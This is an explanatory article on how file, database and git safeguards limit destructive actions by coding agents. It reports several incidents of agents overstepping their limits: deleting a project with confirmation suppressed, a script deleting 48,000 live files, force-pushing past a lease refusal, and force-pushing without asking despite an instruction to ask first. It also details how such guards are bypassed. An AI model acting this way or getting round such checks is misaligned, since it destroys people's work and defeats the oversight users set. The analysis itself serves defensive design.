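Project folders are even harder to protect because people often delete them on purpose. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on a Google forum, an agent trying to remove one conflicting folder deleted a web application's entire directory with the Windows command `rd /s /q`. By default, `rd /s` asks for confirmation, but the agent had included `/q`, which turns that off. The explanation of what went wrong comes from the agent, so it may be unreliable.

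The largest of these losses by number of files involved no standard delete command, as far as published accounts show. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. The project analysed historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, and the agent had completed most of its other tasks successfully.

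The fullest account is in Antipov's Russian report *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026). The developer wanted the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. The script followed the junctions instead of deleting them, and deleted the files they led to, which were the live project.

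The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The rest were deleted by mistake, including part of the `.git` folder, where git keeps a project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

These figures come from the developer, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed them. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the original Reddit post is gone. Still, the mechanism is plausible and the figures are consistent with each other.

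Neither the root guard nor any other default in `rm` applies to this case, because the agent's script did the deleting. But when `rm` deletes a directory that contains a symbolic link, the usual kind of link on Linux, it removes the link and leaves the target alone. Programmers settled that behaviour long ago, but an agent that writes its own deletion code has to get such details right again, and this one didn't. A check modelled on `--one-file-system` would not fix the problem, since a junction, like a bind mount, can lead to another folder on the same disk.

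Claude Code also has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach. Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. It's hard to say whether the sandbox would have saved the project, because the agent presumably needed write access to at least some of the project's files.

### How much a guard on one directory helps

None of the five agent accidents had `/` as a target, so the guard prevented none of them. It may have prevented others that public reports leave out, because nobody posts about it when `rm` refuses and no files are lost. Nobody seems to have counted those cases. The guard has almost no downside, so it would be worth keeping even if it very rarely stopped a deletion.

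`rm` could also compare each operand with the user's home directory, as it does with the root directory. This would have caught the Mac case, the profile folder and, if Guillemot's description is exact, the 700 GB case. Some test scripts set `HOME` to a temporary directory and delete it afterwards, so the check would have to use the home directory registered for the account instead of the variable. `~/*` would still get through, for the same reason as `/*`. No list of special directories can include project folders, because whether one is disposable depends on its contents and whether another copy exists.

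In the Steam case, file permissions gave more protection than the root guard. The script ran as an ordinary user, so it couldn't delete the operating system's files, even though the asterisk had put them on the list. The operating system enforces permissions on every program, including a script that an agent has just written. An agent with its own account, able to write only to its current project, could not have deleted anybody's home directory with any of these commands. It could still have destroyed the project, so the developer would also need a backup that the agent can't write to. Keyvin's backup drive was attached and writable, so the script deleted its contents too.

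## SQL guards against deleting or updating every row

A database has its own accounts and commands, so the safeguards in `rm` don't protect it. An agent that can't delete files on a server may still be able to empty every table over a database connection.

In SQL, `UPDATE` changes rows and `DELETE` removes them. Either can include a `WHERE` clause, a condition that selects which rows to act on. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` removes one order, and `DELETE FROM orders` removes all of them. The second is an unbounded statement, an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` with no condition limiting the rows it affects.

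### Why a missing WHERE clause means all rows

`SELECT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` apply to every row of a table unless a `WHERE` clause limits them. This is handy for `SELECT`, where the worst result is a very long printout. But it makes the shortest form of `UPDATE` and `DELETE` the most destructive, and a statement left unfinished before its `WHERE` clause is often still valid. Most databases accept `UPDATE` and `DELETE` without the clause. The *DELETE* documentation for Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, marks the `WHERE` clause as optional.

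People tend to omit the WHERE condition by pressing Enter too early, while programs omit it when a value is missing. The post *have you ever accidentally delete all the table data with prisma* describes code that was supposed to delete the child records of one parent. The parent's value was undefined, which left Prisma with an empty filter, so the code deleted every child record in the table. Steam's start-up script failed similarly when its folder variable was empty.

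### MySQL's safe-updates rule

According to the MySQL manual, when the `sql_safe_updates` setting is on, an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` produces an error unless it has a key constraint in its `WHERE` clause, a `LIMIT` clause, or both. A key is a column or group of columns that the database indexes so that it can find matching rows without reading the whole table. The primary key, usually a number called `id`, identifies each row. `LIMIT` sets the maximum number of rows a statement may update or delete.

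A statement therefore passes if it has either a condition on a key or a `LIMIT`. A statement whose only condition is on a column without an index fails unless it also has a `LIMIT`. The manual gives no maximum for the `LIMIT`, so a DELETE with `LIMIT 1000000` passes and can empty any table of up to a million rows.

After Solomon (2013) complained about the documentation's wording in *sql_safe_updates documentation needs improvement*, MySQL revised it to state that a DELETE must have both a key and a `LIMIT`. The current manual no longer includes that requirement, which a 2018 test by MySQL staff contradicted. With the guard on, a DELETE with a list of key values and no `LIMIT` removed 37,135 rows.

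The `mysql` command-line client has an option, `--safe-updates`, that turns the guard on and also limits reading. On connecting, the client sends this statement:

`SET sql_safe_updates=1, sql_select_limit=1000, max_join_size=1000000;`

The second setting cuts off the result of any `SELECT` at 1,000 rows, unless the statement has its own `LIMIT`. The third produces an error if the server estimates that a `SELECT` combining several tables must examine more than a million combinations of rows. The options `--select-limit` and `--max-join-size` change these limits.

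The 1,000-row limit could mislead an agent that lists the rows matching a condition before deleting them. If 30,000 rows match, the agent gets only 1,000 back and may take that for the total. Asking for a count avoids the problem because a count query returns a single row.

The rule doesn't cover `DROP TABLE`, which removes a table, or `TRUNCATE TABLE`, which empties it. The only modifying statements the manual names are `UPDATE` and `DELETE`. *Safe MySQL updates* (sanctum.geek.nz), which recommends the guard, suggests `TRUNCATE` to readers who really want to empty a table, partly because they are less likely to type it by accident. That reasoning is fair for a person, but an agent that has decided to empty a table can use `TRUNCATE` as readily as `DELETE`, and the guard has no effect on the choice.

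### Seven deletions from a table of five rows

The bug report *Server don' delete roqs because of safe_mode even using primary key* (da Costa, 2020) includes a small table, `Discussant`, that records who takes part in which event. Its primary key is `id`, and neither of the other two columns has an index.

| id | Work_at_Event_id | Person_id |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
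| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the guard is on and the table is full again before each of these statements.

| Statement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| `DELETE FROM Discussant` | Error 1175 |
| `DELETE FROM Discussant WHERE id = 5` | One row gone |
| `DELETE FROM Discussant WHERE Person_id = 5` | Error 1175 |
| `DELETE FROM Discussant WHERE Person_id = 5 LIMIT 1` | One row gone |
| `DELETE FROM Discussant WHERE 1` | Error 1175 |
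| `DELETE FROM Discussant WHERE id > 0` | All five rows gone |
| da Costa's DELETE, which finds row 5 through a subquery | Error 1175 |

Singh (2017), in *MySQL, –i-am-a-dummy!*, reports that the guard blocks `WHERE 1`, which means "where true", and gives `WHERE ID > 0` as the way to change a whole table on purpose. Both conditions are true of every row in this example, but the second refers to a key.

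Da Costa complained about the last statement. It deletes the rows whose `id` is returned by a subquery, a `SELECT` nested inside another statement. The subquery selects people at event 1 who are not on a given list, and only row 5 qualifies. When MySQL's staff first tried the statement, it deleted one row as intended. Da Costa then explained that the error appeared in MySQL Workbench, MySQL's graphical client. The staff turned the guard on by hand, got error 1175, and marked the bug as verified. According to the error message, the statement lacks "a WHERE that uses a KEY column", although it has a condition on the primary key.

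So the guard lets through a deletion of five rows and refuses two that would each delete one.

### Why MySQL refuses some keyed statements

MySQL's guard rejects a statement if the optimizer, the part of the server that plans how to run it, plans to read the whole table instead of using an index, even if the statement's condition mentions a key.

Mccullough (2018) reported in *sql_safe_updates behaves inconsistently between delete and select* that a DELETE listing 37,135 key values worked, but one listing 37,136 failed. The extra value pushed the optimizer past its memory limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so it didn't use the index. Adding a `LIMIT` as large as the list allowed the statement to run. The manual describes another case, where a condition compares an indexed text column with a number. MySQL has to convert every text value before comparing it, so it can't use the index.

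A MySQL developer considered replacing the test with a simpler one that would only require a non-constant `WHERE` condition. MySQL kept the test and improved the error message instead. Since versions 5.7.24 and 8.0.13, error 1175 includes the first diagnostic from the optimizer, such as an exceeded memory limit. `EXPLAIN`, which shows a statement's plan without running it, also stopped triggering the error. This helps an agent find out why the guard refused a statement without touching any data.

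Before the fix, the developer suggested raising the memory limit or switching safe updates off. Mccullough answered that switching them off defeats the purpose of having them. By contrast, UCLA's *Get rid of default annoyances in MySQL Workbench* calls the guard a good idea in principle but explains how to turn it off, because it blocks conditions on any column other than an ID. Hohenstein's objection to constant warnings in `rm` also applies here.

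Laursen (2011) pointed out in *safe_update option completely misunderstood in WB* that Workbench itself wrongly described the option as forbidding statements without a `WHERE` clause. MySQL corrected the description in Workbench 5.2.34.

When MySQL wrongly refuses a statement, an agent can add a `LIMIT` to get it through. In one report on MySQL's bug tracker, an UPDATE filtered on an unindexed column went through after the user added `LIMIT 1`. That limit is harmless if exactly one row matches, but if twelve match, MySQL updates one and reports success, and the agent may never notice that the other eleven didn't change.

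### On in Workbench, off almost everywhere else

MySQL Workbench turns safe updates on by default, according to MySQL's *Common Preferences and Configurations*. The MySQL 9.6 manual lists the server's default as off, and the plain `mysql` client leaves them off unless the user turns them on. MariaDB's *sql_safe_updates* also lists the default as off for MariaDB, a database derived from MySQL.

MySQL Workbench blocks unbounded `UPDATE` and `DELETE` statements, but the plain client and programming libraries that agents normally use don't. A developer who has used Workbench for years could easily believe that MySQL itself blocks them. The `rm -i` alias creates the same false confidence.

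The client option's other name, `--i-am-a-dummy`, probably doesn't encourage people to use it. Singh notes that version 3.23.11 introduced both names, and argues that anyone who works on live databases should use the option. But the manual still describes it as useful for beginners, and people with access to a company's live database seldom think of themselves as beginners.

In March 2004 a user asked for a guard without knowing that MySQL already had one (Sleeman, 2004, *Dangerous update/delete protection*). The day before, Sleeman had run an UPDATE without a `WHERE` clause on a table of 30,000 rows that people had typed in by hand. Within a few seconds, the statement set an important field to `NULL`, SQL's marker for a missing value, in every row. Restoring the data from backups took 12 hours. Sleeman proposed a server option that would refuse an UPDATE like this one unless the user added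 a condition such as `where 1 = 1`.

MySQL's staff replied that the client already had `--safe-updates`. Sleeman hadn't heard of it, and still wanted protection for other programs. Peter Gulutzan of MySQL closed the request, saying that anyone who wanted to could run `SET SQL_SAFE_UPDATES = TRUE` when starting.

Sleeman asked for an option, not a default, so that people who change whole tables on purpose would notice no difference. But the exchange is a good argument for a default, because Sleeman learned of the existing option only after losing the data. *Using "Safe Updates" To Prevent Unbounded UPDATE And DELETE Statements In MySQL* describes the same experience. Its author, the web developer Ben Nadel, had never heard of the feature until somebody mentioned it in reply to a tweet about an UPDATE that had just changed every row of a table.

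Whether the guard applies to an agent depends on how it is turned on. *Safe MySQL updates* uses a shell alias, which an agent's non-interactive shell usually ignores. Singh puts the option in `.my.cnf`, a settings file the `mysql` client reads at startup, so the guard also applies to an agent that runs `mysql` under the same account. For programs that connect through a library, Nadel adds `sessionVariables=SQL_SAFE_UPDATES=1` to the connection string, which holds the database's address and connection options. An administrator can also change the default for every new connection to the server.

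In all these cases, one statement removes the guard. The tutorial *MySQL – How to turn off safe mode* gives it as `SET sql_safe_updates=0;`, which affects only the current session. The server runs the check, but each session can turn it off, so the guard is about as easy to bypass as a client-side one. One of Nadel's colleagues saw this as an advantage, since a company could leave the guard on in production and let people turn it off when they needed to. In Workbench, turning it off requires a new connection, and the error message includes instructions.

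The guard can also disappear without anyone switching it off. When the `mysql` client loses its connection, it reconnects and resends the statement, but the new session doesn't keep the old one's settings. If somebody turned the guard on with a `SET` statement, the resent statement runs without it. Starting the client with `--skip-reconnect` prevents this.

### PostgreSQL and pg-safeupdate

PostgreSQL has no such built-in guard. David Fetter's *Make it possible to disallow WHERE-less UPDATE and DELETE* (July 2016) offered the project's developers a patch that would have added one. The guard would have been off by default, and only a superuser could have changed its settings. Another developer responded only with `DELETE FROM tbl WHERE true; ?`. Fetter replied that the patch deliberately allowed this for people who mean to change every row.

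The guard was released a week later as an extension, an add-on that the server loads. PGXN's *Release History* dates the first version of pg-safeupdate to 28 July 2016 and credits Robert Haas, a PostgreSQL developer, for code. The extension was originally meant to protect data behind PostgREST, a program that lets web applications read and write PostgreSQL tables directly.

The rule is simpler than MySQL's. An UPDATE or DELETE without conditions fails with a message such as "UPDATE requires a WHERE clause", but any condition is enough, whether or not it uses an index. This means da Costa's DELETE would run, as would a statement with `WHERE 1=1`, which PGXN's *Require SQL Where Clause* gives as the way to update all the records in a table. Since version 1.1, the extension also catches an UPDATE inside a larger query that begins with `SELECT`-style syntax. A search for statements starting with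 `UPDATE` would miss such a query.

A user can load the extension for one session, and an administrator can load it for one database or the whole server. Supabase's *pg-safeupdate* shows how to enable it for a single role (PostgreSQL's term for an account), so a team can guard the agent's account without affecting the administrators' accounts. The documentation describes `SET safeupdate.enabled=0` as an administrative off switch but doesn't state which accounts can use it, so a team that relies on the guard should check whether the agent's account can turn it off.

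### BigQuery's mandatory clause

Google Cloud's *Data manipulation language (DML) statements in GoogleSQL* requires every UPDATE and DELETE in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, to contain `WHERE` followed by a condition. A statement without one is invalid, whichever program sends it. Users don't have to turn this rule on, and no flag overrides it.

However, according to the same documentation, users should write `WHERE true` to update all rows and use `TRUNCATE TABLE` to delete all rows. An agent that knows the syntax can write `WHERE true` without special permission. The requirement still catches a `WHERE` clause that somebody forgot or a program dropped, and it applies to every user, whereas MySQL and PostgreSQL don't enforce such a requirement by default.

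### ClickHouse and the size of a table

Unlike the other designs, ClickHouse, a database for analysing very large tables, refuses `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE` if the table exceeds a certain size. It has a similar limit for dropping a partition, a section of a table that the database stores separately. The usual limit is 50 GB, according to Huawei Cloud's *Failed to Delete a ClickHouse Table or Partition*. In ClickHouse's own cloud service it is 1 TB. Tencent Cloud's *clickhouse 在单表或单分区超过50GB时,将无法直接删除* shows ClickHouse refusing to drop a 56.20 GB partition, in a message that includes instructions for bypassing the limit.

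There are two main ways past it. The first is the setting `max_table_size_to_drop`, where 0 means no limit. According to ClickHouse's documentation, a value set in a single query overrides the server's value. An agent could therefore repeat its DROP statement with the setting added, unless an administrator has fixed the setting for its account. The second is an empty file called `force_drop_table` in a particular directory on the server. Pulse's *ClickHouse DB::Exception* notes that one successful drop uses up the file, so it can't authorise the next one by accident. An agent with only a database connection can't create the file, but one with a shell on the server may be able to.

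Table size is a crude measure of value, since a 60 GB table of old web logs triggers the guard and a 2 GB table of customers doesn't. But the check doesn't depend on how a statement is phrased, and it never blocks a harmless statement on a small table. An agent that raises the limit to just above the table's size has at least read that size, whereas setting the limit to 0 turns off the check for every table.

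### Prisma 8's query checks

Prisma 8 can check queries inside the application, before they reach the database. To enable this, a project has to add `lints()` to its database settings as middleware, which is code that runs around every query. It blocks a DELETE or UPDATE without a `WHERE` clause by default, according to Prisma's *Built-in* documentation. A project can lower this rule to a warning but can't switch off the rule alone, and nobody sees the warning unless the project has set up logging.

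The best part of the design is that Prisma 8 blocks empty filters. `.where({})` looks like a condition but adds none, which is how the team with the undefined parent lost its child records. For a script that should change every row, Prisma recommends a condition such as "`id` is not null" because it makes the intent explicit in the query. The alternative is to use a separate database client for that script, with the rule lowered to a warning.

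The two rules don't cover raw SQL, meaning statements that a programmer or agent writes out as text. For those, the middleware searches the text for a few other patterns. By default it blocks a handwritten `select *`, which only reads data, but allows a handwritten unbounded DELETE. Prisma's *How middleware works* includes a sample check that a project could add, which looks for text that starts with `DELETE ` and lacks ` WHERE `. The check is case-sensitive, so `delete from` in lowercase would pass. With the project generator's files, the guard is also absent when a developer starts the application with `npm run dev:composer`, because the application then never uses the middleware listed in the usual settings file.

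Madden says the check is meant to give fast feedback in development and testing, so that an agent corrects its code before it reaches production. A refusal followed by a retry is therefore the desired result. The check is not reliable protection for a live database, because an agent that edits the project's code can also edit the line containing `lints()`, although a reviewer would see that edit. Biome, a program that checks JavaScript code for likely mistakes, catches the error earlier, before anybody runs the code. Its rule *noDrizzleDeleteWithoutWhere (JavaScript)* flags deletions without a condition in code for Drizzle, a rival of Prisma.

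### Whether `WHERE true` shows intent

Fetter and Prisma both treat an always-true condition as a sign that the user means to delete or update every row. This is reasonable if the condition was in the statement from the start, since people rarely type `WHERE 1=1` by accident.

A condition is weaker evidence when the agent adds it only after a refusal. If an agent meant to delete one customer's orders and left out the condition, the refusal helps, because the customer's number is in its prompt and it can add the right clause. But suppose an agent wants to empty the table because it wrongly believes it is working on a test database. It adds `WHERE true` and tries again. The condition confirms that the agent wants to delete every row, which was never in doubt, but the agent still hasn't checked which database it is connected to.

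The phrase probably becomes more of a formality the more often people need it. In BigQuery, everyone who updates a whole table has to write `WHERE true`, so it carries little information. In a Prisma project, an "is not null" condition on a primary key is unusual enough to make a reviewer pause. MySQL is the worst in this respect because it rejects the plain form, `WHERE 1`, but accepts `WHERE id > 0`, which looks like an ordinary filter to anyone skimming a transcript.

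MySQL's `LIMIT` caps how many rows a statement can delete or update, which an always-true condition can't do. An agent that counts the matching rows, finds 12, and then runs its DELETE with `LIMIT 12` can't remove more than 12 rows even if the condition is wrong. MySQL doesn't require the limit to come from a count, so whoever sets up the agent has to instruct it to count first.

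## Force pushes in git and the lease check

Git, which most software teams use to share code, keeps old versions of every file, so mistakes are easier to undo than in a database table. But a developer or agent can still remove a colleague's latest work from the shared copy with a single push. Git refuses such a push by default. It has several overrides that look alike but protect different amounts of the colleague's work.

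### Why git refuses an ordinary push

A commit is a snapshot of a project's files that also records which commit came before it. Every commit has its own ID, and editing a commit produces a new commit with a different ID. A branch is a name that points to one commit, called its tip. The branch's history is all the commits that lead up to that tip.

Each developer works in a clone, a copy of the project and its history, and shares work through another copy on a server, called the remote. `git push` sends commits to the remote and moves the remote's branch to a new tip. `git fetch` downloads other people's commits and updates the clone's remote-tracking references, such as `origin/main`, which record where the remote's branches pointed at last contact. It does not change the developer's own branches. `git pull` fetches and then combines the new commits with the developer's own branch.

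By default, a push can only add commits to a branch. The old tip must be part of the new tip's history, and Git's manual calls this a fast-forward. Suppose two people start from commit X. One adds commit A and pushes it. The other adds commit B, also on top of X, and tries to push. Git rejects the second push because B's history doesn't contain A. Moving the branch to B would drop A, and everybody would then build on B.

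adamj.eu's *Git*, a tutorial on force pushing, reproduces the refusal. Its hint suggests `git pull` and doesn't mention `--force`, whereas Prisma's refusal printed the exact flag. The hint does send readers to a note in the manual, and the end of that note names `git push --force`, for cases where the user really means to lose history.

The rule covers updating a branch but not deleting it, so `git push origin :experimental` deletes the remote branch `experimental` without any override flag, unless someone has configured the server to forbid deletions.

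Git also refuses many harmless pushes. `git commit --amend` replaces the latest commit with a corrected one, and `git rebase` rebuilds a series of commits on a new starting point. After either command, the old tip is no longer in the branch's history, so the next push fails even if nobody else uses the repository. Pulling, as the hint suggests, would bring the old version back. Developers who tidy their commits before a review therefore routinely have to override the refusal.

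The simplest override is `--force`, which moves the remote branch regardless of what it currently points to. It applies to every branch in the push, so with some settings it can overwrite branches the user wasn't thinking about. A plus sign in front of a branch name forces only that branch. The remote may keep the overwritten commits for a while, but somebody has to notice they are missing in order to recover them.

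### The lease as a compare-and-swap

Junio Hamano, who maintains git, added a narrower override in 2013. According to his commit message, the option was first called "cas", for compare-and-swap, which nobody liked because it was too technical. The second name, "lockref", wrongly suggested that the option would block other people's pushes. The third was `--force-with-lease`.

Compare-and-swap is a way of changing a value that other people may also be changing. The caller supplies the value it expects to find and the value it wants to write, and the change goes through only if the expected value is still there. For a push, the value is the ID of the commit at the tip of the remote branch:

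`if remote tip = expected commit, then remote tip becomes new commit; otherwise refuse`

The git client compares the commit ID it expects the remote branch to have with the ID the server reports when the push begins. The lease is therefore a client-side check, and adding `--force` to the same command turns it off.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a branch called `feature`, whose tip is Ana's commit A. Ana amends A to fix a typo, which produces A2. Meanwhile, Ben adds commit B on top of A and pushes, so the remote branch now points to B. Ana hasn't seen B and wants to replace A with A2 on the remote.

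| Ana's command | Expected tip | Actual tip | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `git push` | None | B | Refusal |
| `git push --force` | None | B | A2 replaces A and B |
| `git push --force-with-lease=feature:A` | A | B | Refusal |
| `git push --force-with-lease`, no fetch since Ben's push | A | B | Refusal |
| `git push --force-with-lease`, after a fetch | B | B | A2 replaces A and B |

In the third row, Ana names A as the commit she expects. (A real command would contain its ID or a label she had attached to it.) Git finds B instead and refuses with the words "stale info". If Ben hadn't pushed, the same command would have replaced A with A2, as Ana wanted.

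In the last two rows, Ana leaves out the expected commit, so git takes it from the remote-tracking reference `origin/feature`. That reference points to A until Ana's clone contacts the remote, so git uses the right commit at first. After a fetch moves the reference to B, the expected tip matches the actual tip, and the push removes Ben's commit from the branch even though Ana never looked at it.

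The guess is right only if Ana has seen everything her clone has downloaded and is willing to overwrite it. Costa's *Force push with care* (2016) recommended the short form as a way to force push "without the risk of unintentionally overwriting someone else's work". The short form removes that risk in the fourth row but not in the fifth.

### Editors that fetch every three minutes

The problem came up on git's mailing list in April 2017. McCutchen (2017), in *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*, pointed out that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code fetched every three minutes by default. For anyone using it, `--force-with-lease` was hardly better than `--force`.

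Stefan Haller replied that people could defeat the check without any such editor. A developer might rewrite a shared branch, run `git fetch` to get the latest `master`, rebase onto it, and push with the lease. Haller's colleagues did this all the time. But a plain `git fetch` updates the references for every branch, including the shared one. Pulling a different branch to help a colleague with a bug has the same effect.

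Jeff King suggested labelling the starting point by hand:

`git tag base master`

`git rebase -i master`

`git push --force-with-lease=master:base master:master`

The label `base` stays on the same commit no matter how often something fetches. The developer has to set it from their own branch before the rewrite, because `origin/master` may already include work they haven't seen. King conceded that the procedure was a pain, and Haller thought people would forget it.

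Haller wanted git to keep the label itself by recording, after every push and successful pull, the last remote commit that each branch had taken in. Haller's rule was that the lease might sometimes refuse a push by mistake but must never allow one by mistake. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but the proposal was hard to implement. A pull with conflicting edits isn't finished until the developer resolves them, so git would also have had to track unfinished pulls.

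The manual still includes a warning about background fetches that Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason added, along with a workaround that Jakub Narębski suggested and Bjarmason tested. In the workaround, the developer registers the same server a second time under another name, such as `origin-push`, and uses that name only for pushing. When an editor fetches `origin`, the second set of references does not change. However, `git fetch --all` updates both sets and defeats the workaround.

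### Whether the guess is worse than no check

That July, *push: add config option to --force-with-lease by default* (Mazzoli, 2017) proposed a setting that would make `--force` behave like the guessed lease. Hamano objected. He ranked the lease with an explicit commit first, plain `--force` second because everyone knows it is dangerous, and the guessed lease last because it "pretends to be safer but is not".

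The argument is about how people behave, because the guessed lease never overwrites anything that `--force` would have spared. People who trust the lease may not look at the remote before pushing, as they may do when they type `--force` and know that nothing is checking the push. Hamano repeated the point in 2021, when a user asked why the lease wasn't the default, and said that the guessed form gives users a "false sense of security".

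Bjarmason disagreed. The guessed lease succeeds only if the remote's tip matches the reference in the developer's clone, so the clone must already hold a copy of any commits the push overwrites. After a plain `--force`, the only copy of those commits may be on the server or on the colleague's machine. Bjarmason had often helped inexperienced colleagues after a bad force push and wanted that local copy to always exist. He also noted that Stack Overflow had over 100,000 results for git with `--force` and about 500 with `--force-with-lease`, so most people were using the option with no protection.

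Neither side had data on whether people check less carefully when they use the lease. Bjarmason seems right that the guessed form does less damage on any given push. Hamano's argument is stronger as a reason not to recommend it. A local copy helps only if somebody notices the loss, and a developer who believes the lease prevented any loss has no reason to look for one.

Hamano also wrote a patch to disable the guessed form by default, but git never adopted it. In the discussion *Would a config var for --force-with-lease be useful?* (Johnson, 2018), he suggested declaring the guessed form a failed experiment. The current manual still labels the guessed form experimental, 13 years after its introduction.

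### What `--force-if-includes` adds

In the same 2018 discussion, Johannes Schindelin proposed using the reflog, which records, in each clone, the commits that a local branch has pointed to. If Ana's branch has ever contained B, then B appears in the reflog or in the history of a commit listed there, but not if she only fetched B.

Two years later Kaushik (2020), in *push: make --force-with-lease safer*, turned the idea into a patch. After several revisions it became the option `--force-if-includes`, which Ana would use like this:

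`git push --force-with-lease --force-if-includes`

Git first makes the usual comparison, which passes after a fetch because both values are B. It then searches the reflog of Ana's `feature` branch for B and rejects the push because the branch never included it. If Ana runs `git pull --rebase`, which rebuilds her work on top of B, the second check passes too.

According to the manual, `--force-if-includes` does nothing if the user states the expected commit, since there is then no guess to check, or if the user leaves out `--force-with-lease`. In the latter case, `git push --force-if-includes` is an ordinary push, and `git push --force --force-if-includes` is an ordinary forced push. The second command looks safe but would delete Ben's commit.

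Schindelin complained in 2021 that the pair of flags was so unwieldy that even he didn't type it, and suggested that the new option should switch on the lease automatically, which it still doesn't do. However, a user can set `push.useForceIfIncludes` to `true` once to apply the extra check to every guessed lease.

The check passes if the branch once contained the colleague's commit, even if it no longer does. In one of Git's own tests, a clone pulls in two commits that another clone has pushed, drops them in a local rebase, and pushes with both flags. The test expects the push to succeed. This is reasonable for a developer who removed the commits on purpose, but the push also succeeds for one who removed them by mistake while resolving a conflict.

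### An agent that fetches and retries

It is sensible for an agent to fetch after git refuses a push, because it has to contact the remote to find out what changed. But fetching also updates the remote-tracking branch, which `--force-with-lease` compares against the remote when no expected value is given, so the lease check then passes.

Suppose an agent doing Ana's job amends A, runs `git push --force-with-lease`, and gets the error "stale info". Stale information usually calls for a refresh, so the agent runs `git fetch` and repeats the push. The second push succeeds and removes Ben's commit. The agent uses the same push command both times and never types `--force`, so a search of the transcript for lease overrides would find nothing. In the terms Woo and colleagues use for tool errors, the agent treats the refusal as fixable when it should have stopped to investigate.

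A post on the developer blog of Karakun (2026) describes a case in which Claude bypassed the lease check. Claude had amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`, leaving git to guess the expected state of the remote branch. Git refused the push because of stale information, and Claude immediately pushed again with plain `--force`, without fetching or inspecting the remote. The push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit, so no work was lost, but Claude hadn't checked that beforehand. The developer had assumed that the lease was the safe form of force push, but in a later test, a push with the lease after a fetch went through and discarded two commits.

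One agent's force push can overwrite another agent's work. In *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, 孫昊 describes running two agent sessions on one repository, both fetching from and pushing to `main`. The second session's push overwrote the first's commits, which held four files and 30 minutes of work. Recovery took less than five minutes. Sessions that fetch before every push have the problem Hamano described in 2018: the guessed lease has no value over `--force` because the reference is nearly always up to date.

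Agents also use `--force-with-lease` without an expected value when nobody has told them to. In *Tell HN*, a January 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, a user of the coding tool Cursor had told its agent to ask before any git operation. After resolving a conflict during a rebase, the agent ran `git push --force-with-lease` without asking, and added a flag that skips local checks. It explained afterwards that a force push is expected after a rebase. This is true, so a rule about asking first has to cover `--force-with-lease` as well as `--force`.

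CleverThis' *Git Push Util*, a set of instructions for an agent's push step, handles the refusal better. If git rejects the push, the step returns a failure and reports that the remote has commits the clone lacks, without fetching or trying again. This prevents the retry described above, but the step uses the guessed lease, so it would still overwrite a colleague's commit if an earlier step had fetched it.

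### Which form protects Ben's commit

After a fetch, git still blocks two of the forced pushes from overwriting B. One explicitly names A as the commit the lease expects, and the other lets git guess the expected commit but adds `--force-if-includes`.

The explicit form is stronger, provided that the expected commit comes from before the agent's work began. Git will then keep rejecting the push however often the agent fetches and retries. But if the agent responds by looking up the remote's current tip and putting that ID in the command, the check can pass even when the agent's work leaves out the new commits. It would be safer for the harness to record the commit when the task starts and to build the push command itself. Git would then occasionally reject a push unnecessarily. If the agent properly rebases its work onto B and then needs to force the push, somebody has to approve B as the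 new expected commit.

`--force-if-includes` needs less preparation, and setting `push.useForceIfIncludes` in advance would protect Ben from an agent that types the guessed lease out of habit. An agent can satisfy this check by pulling B into its branch, which is usually the right thing to do, but the check won't detect whether the agent later drops B.

Neither form checks what the agent pushes. If B was already on the branch when the task started and the agent loses it in a careless rebase, even the explicit lease passes, because the remote hasn't changed. Neither form stops the agent from using `--force` instead. Only a rule on the server, such as a protected branch, can do that.

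Git's default is stricter than any of these forms, since an ordinary push can't rewrite a branch. The dispute was over what `--force` should mean when a user overrides that refusal. The explicit lease can't be the default because git can't determine which commit the user has in mind. Hamano rejected the guessed lease for the reasons above, and also came to think that `--force` must always force, since scripts rely on it as a last resort. Constantin Weißer pointed out in Johnson's thread that if a setting turned `--force` into a lease, a user who had checked the remote and still wanted to overwrite it would need another way to do so.

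The second version of Kaushik's patches would have turned the reflog check on by default for guessed leases, but later versions made it optional. Schindelin had acknowledged that the check would sometimes refuse legitimate pushes, because a developer may fetch a colleague's commit, read it and decide to discard it. He expected this to be rare.

In July 2017 Stefan Beller suggested that git could instead list the commits a guessed lease was about to remove and ask the user to type "yes". He saw that this would be awkward for scripts, and an agent usually has no terminal to answer from. But the list would be useful even without the question. An agent that sees "stale info" learns only that something has changed, and it has to run more commands to find out that the change is Ben's commit.

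## Rules held by the server: protected branches and deletion protection

Git's refusal of an ordinary push, the lease check and the reflog check all run in the git client, on the developer's or agent's machine. `--force` overrides all three and sends the update anyway, but if a rule on the server forbids the change, the push fails whatever flags the client used.

The error message is also different. GitHub's *About protected branches* gives an example that begins "remote: error: GH006: Protected branch update failed for refs/heads/main", where `remote:` marks text from the server. The next line gives the reason, in this case that a reviewer had asked for changes. The message includes no override flag because no flag would help. An agent that reads it can do what the rule requires, ask somebody, or try to change the rule.

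### Git's own server settings

When `receive.denyNonFastForwards` is on, a Git server rejects any push that would drop commits from a branch, "even if that push is forced" (Git manual). The setting is normally off, but Schindelin (2006), in *add receive.denyNonFastforwards config variable*, turned it on by default for repositories created with git's `--shared` option, reasoning that people who share a repository are very unlikely to want forced pushes to succeed.

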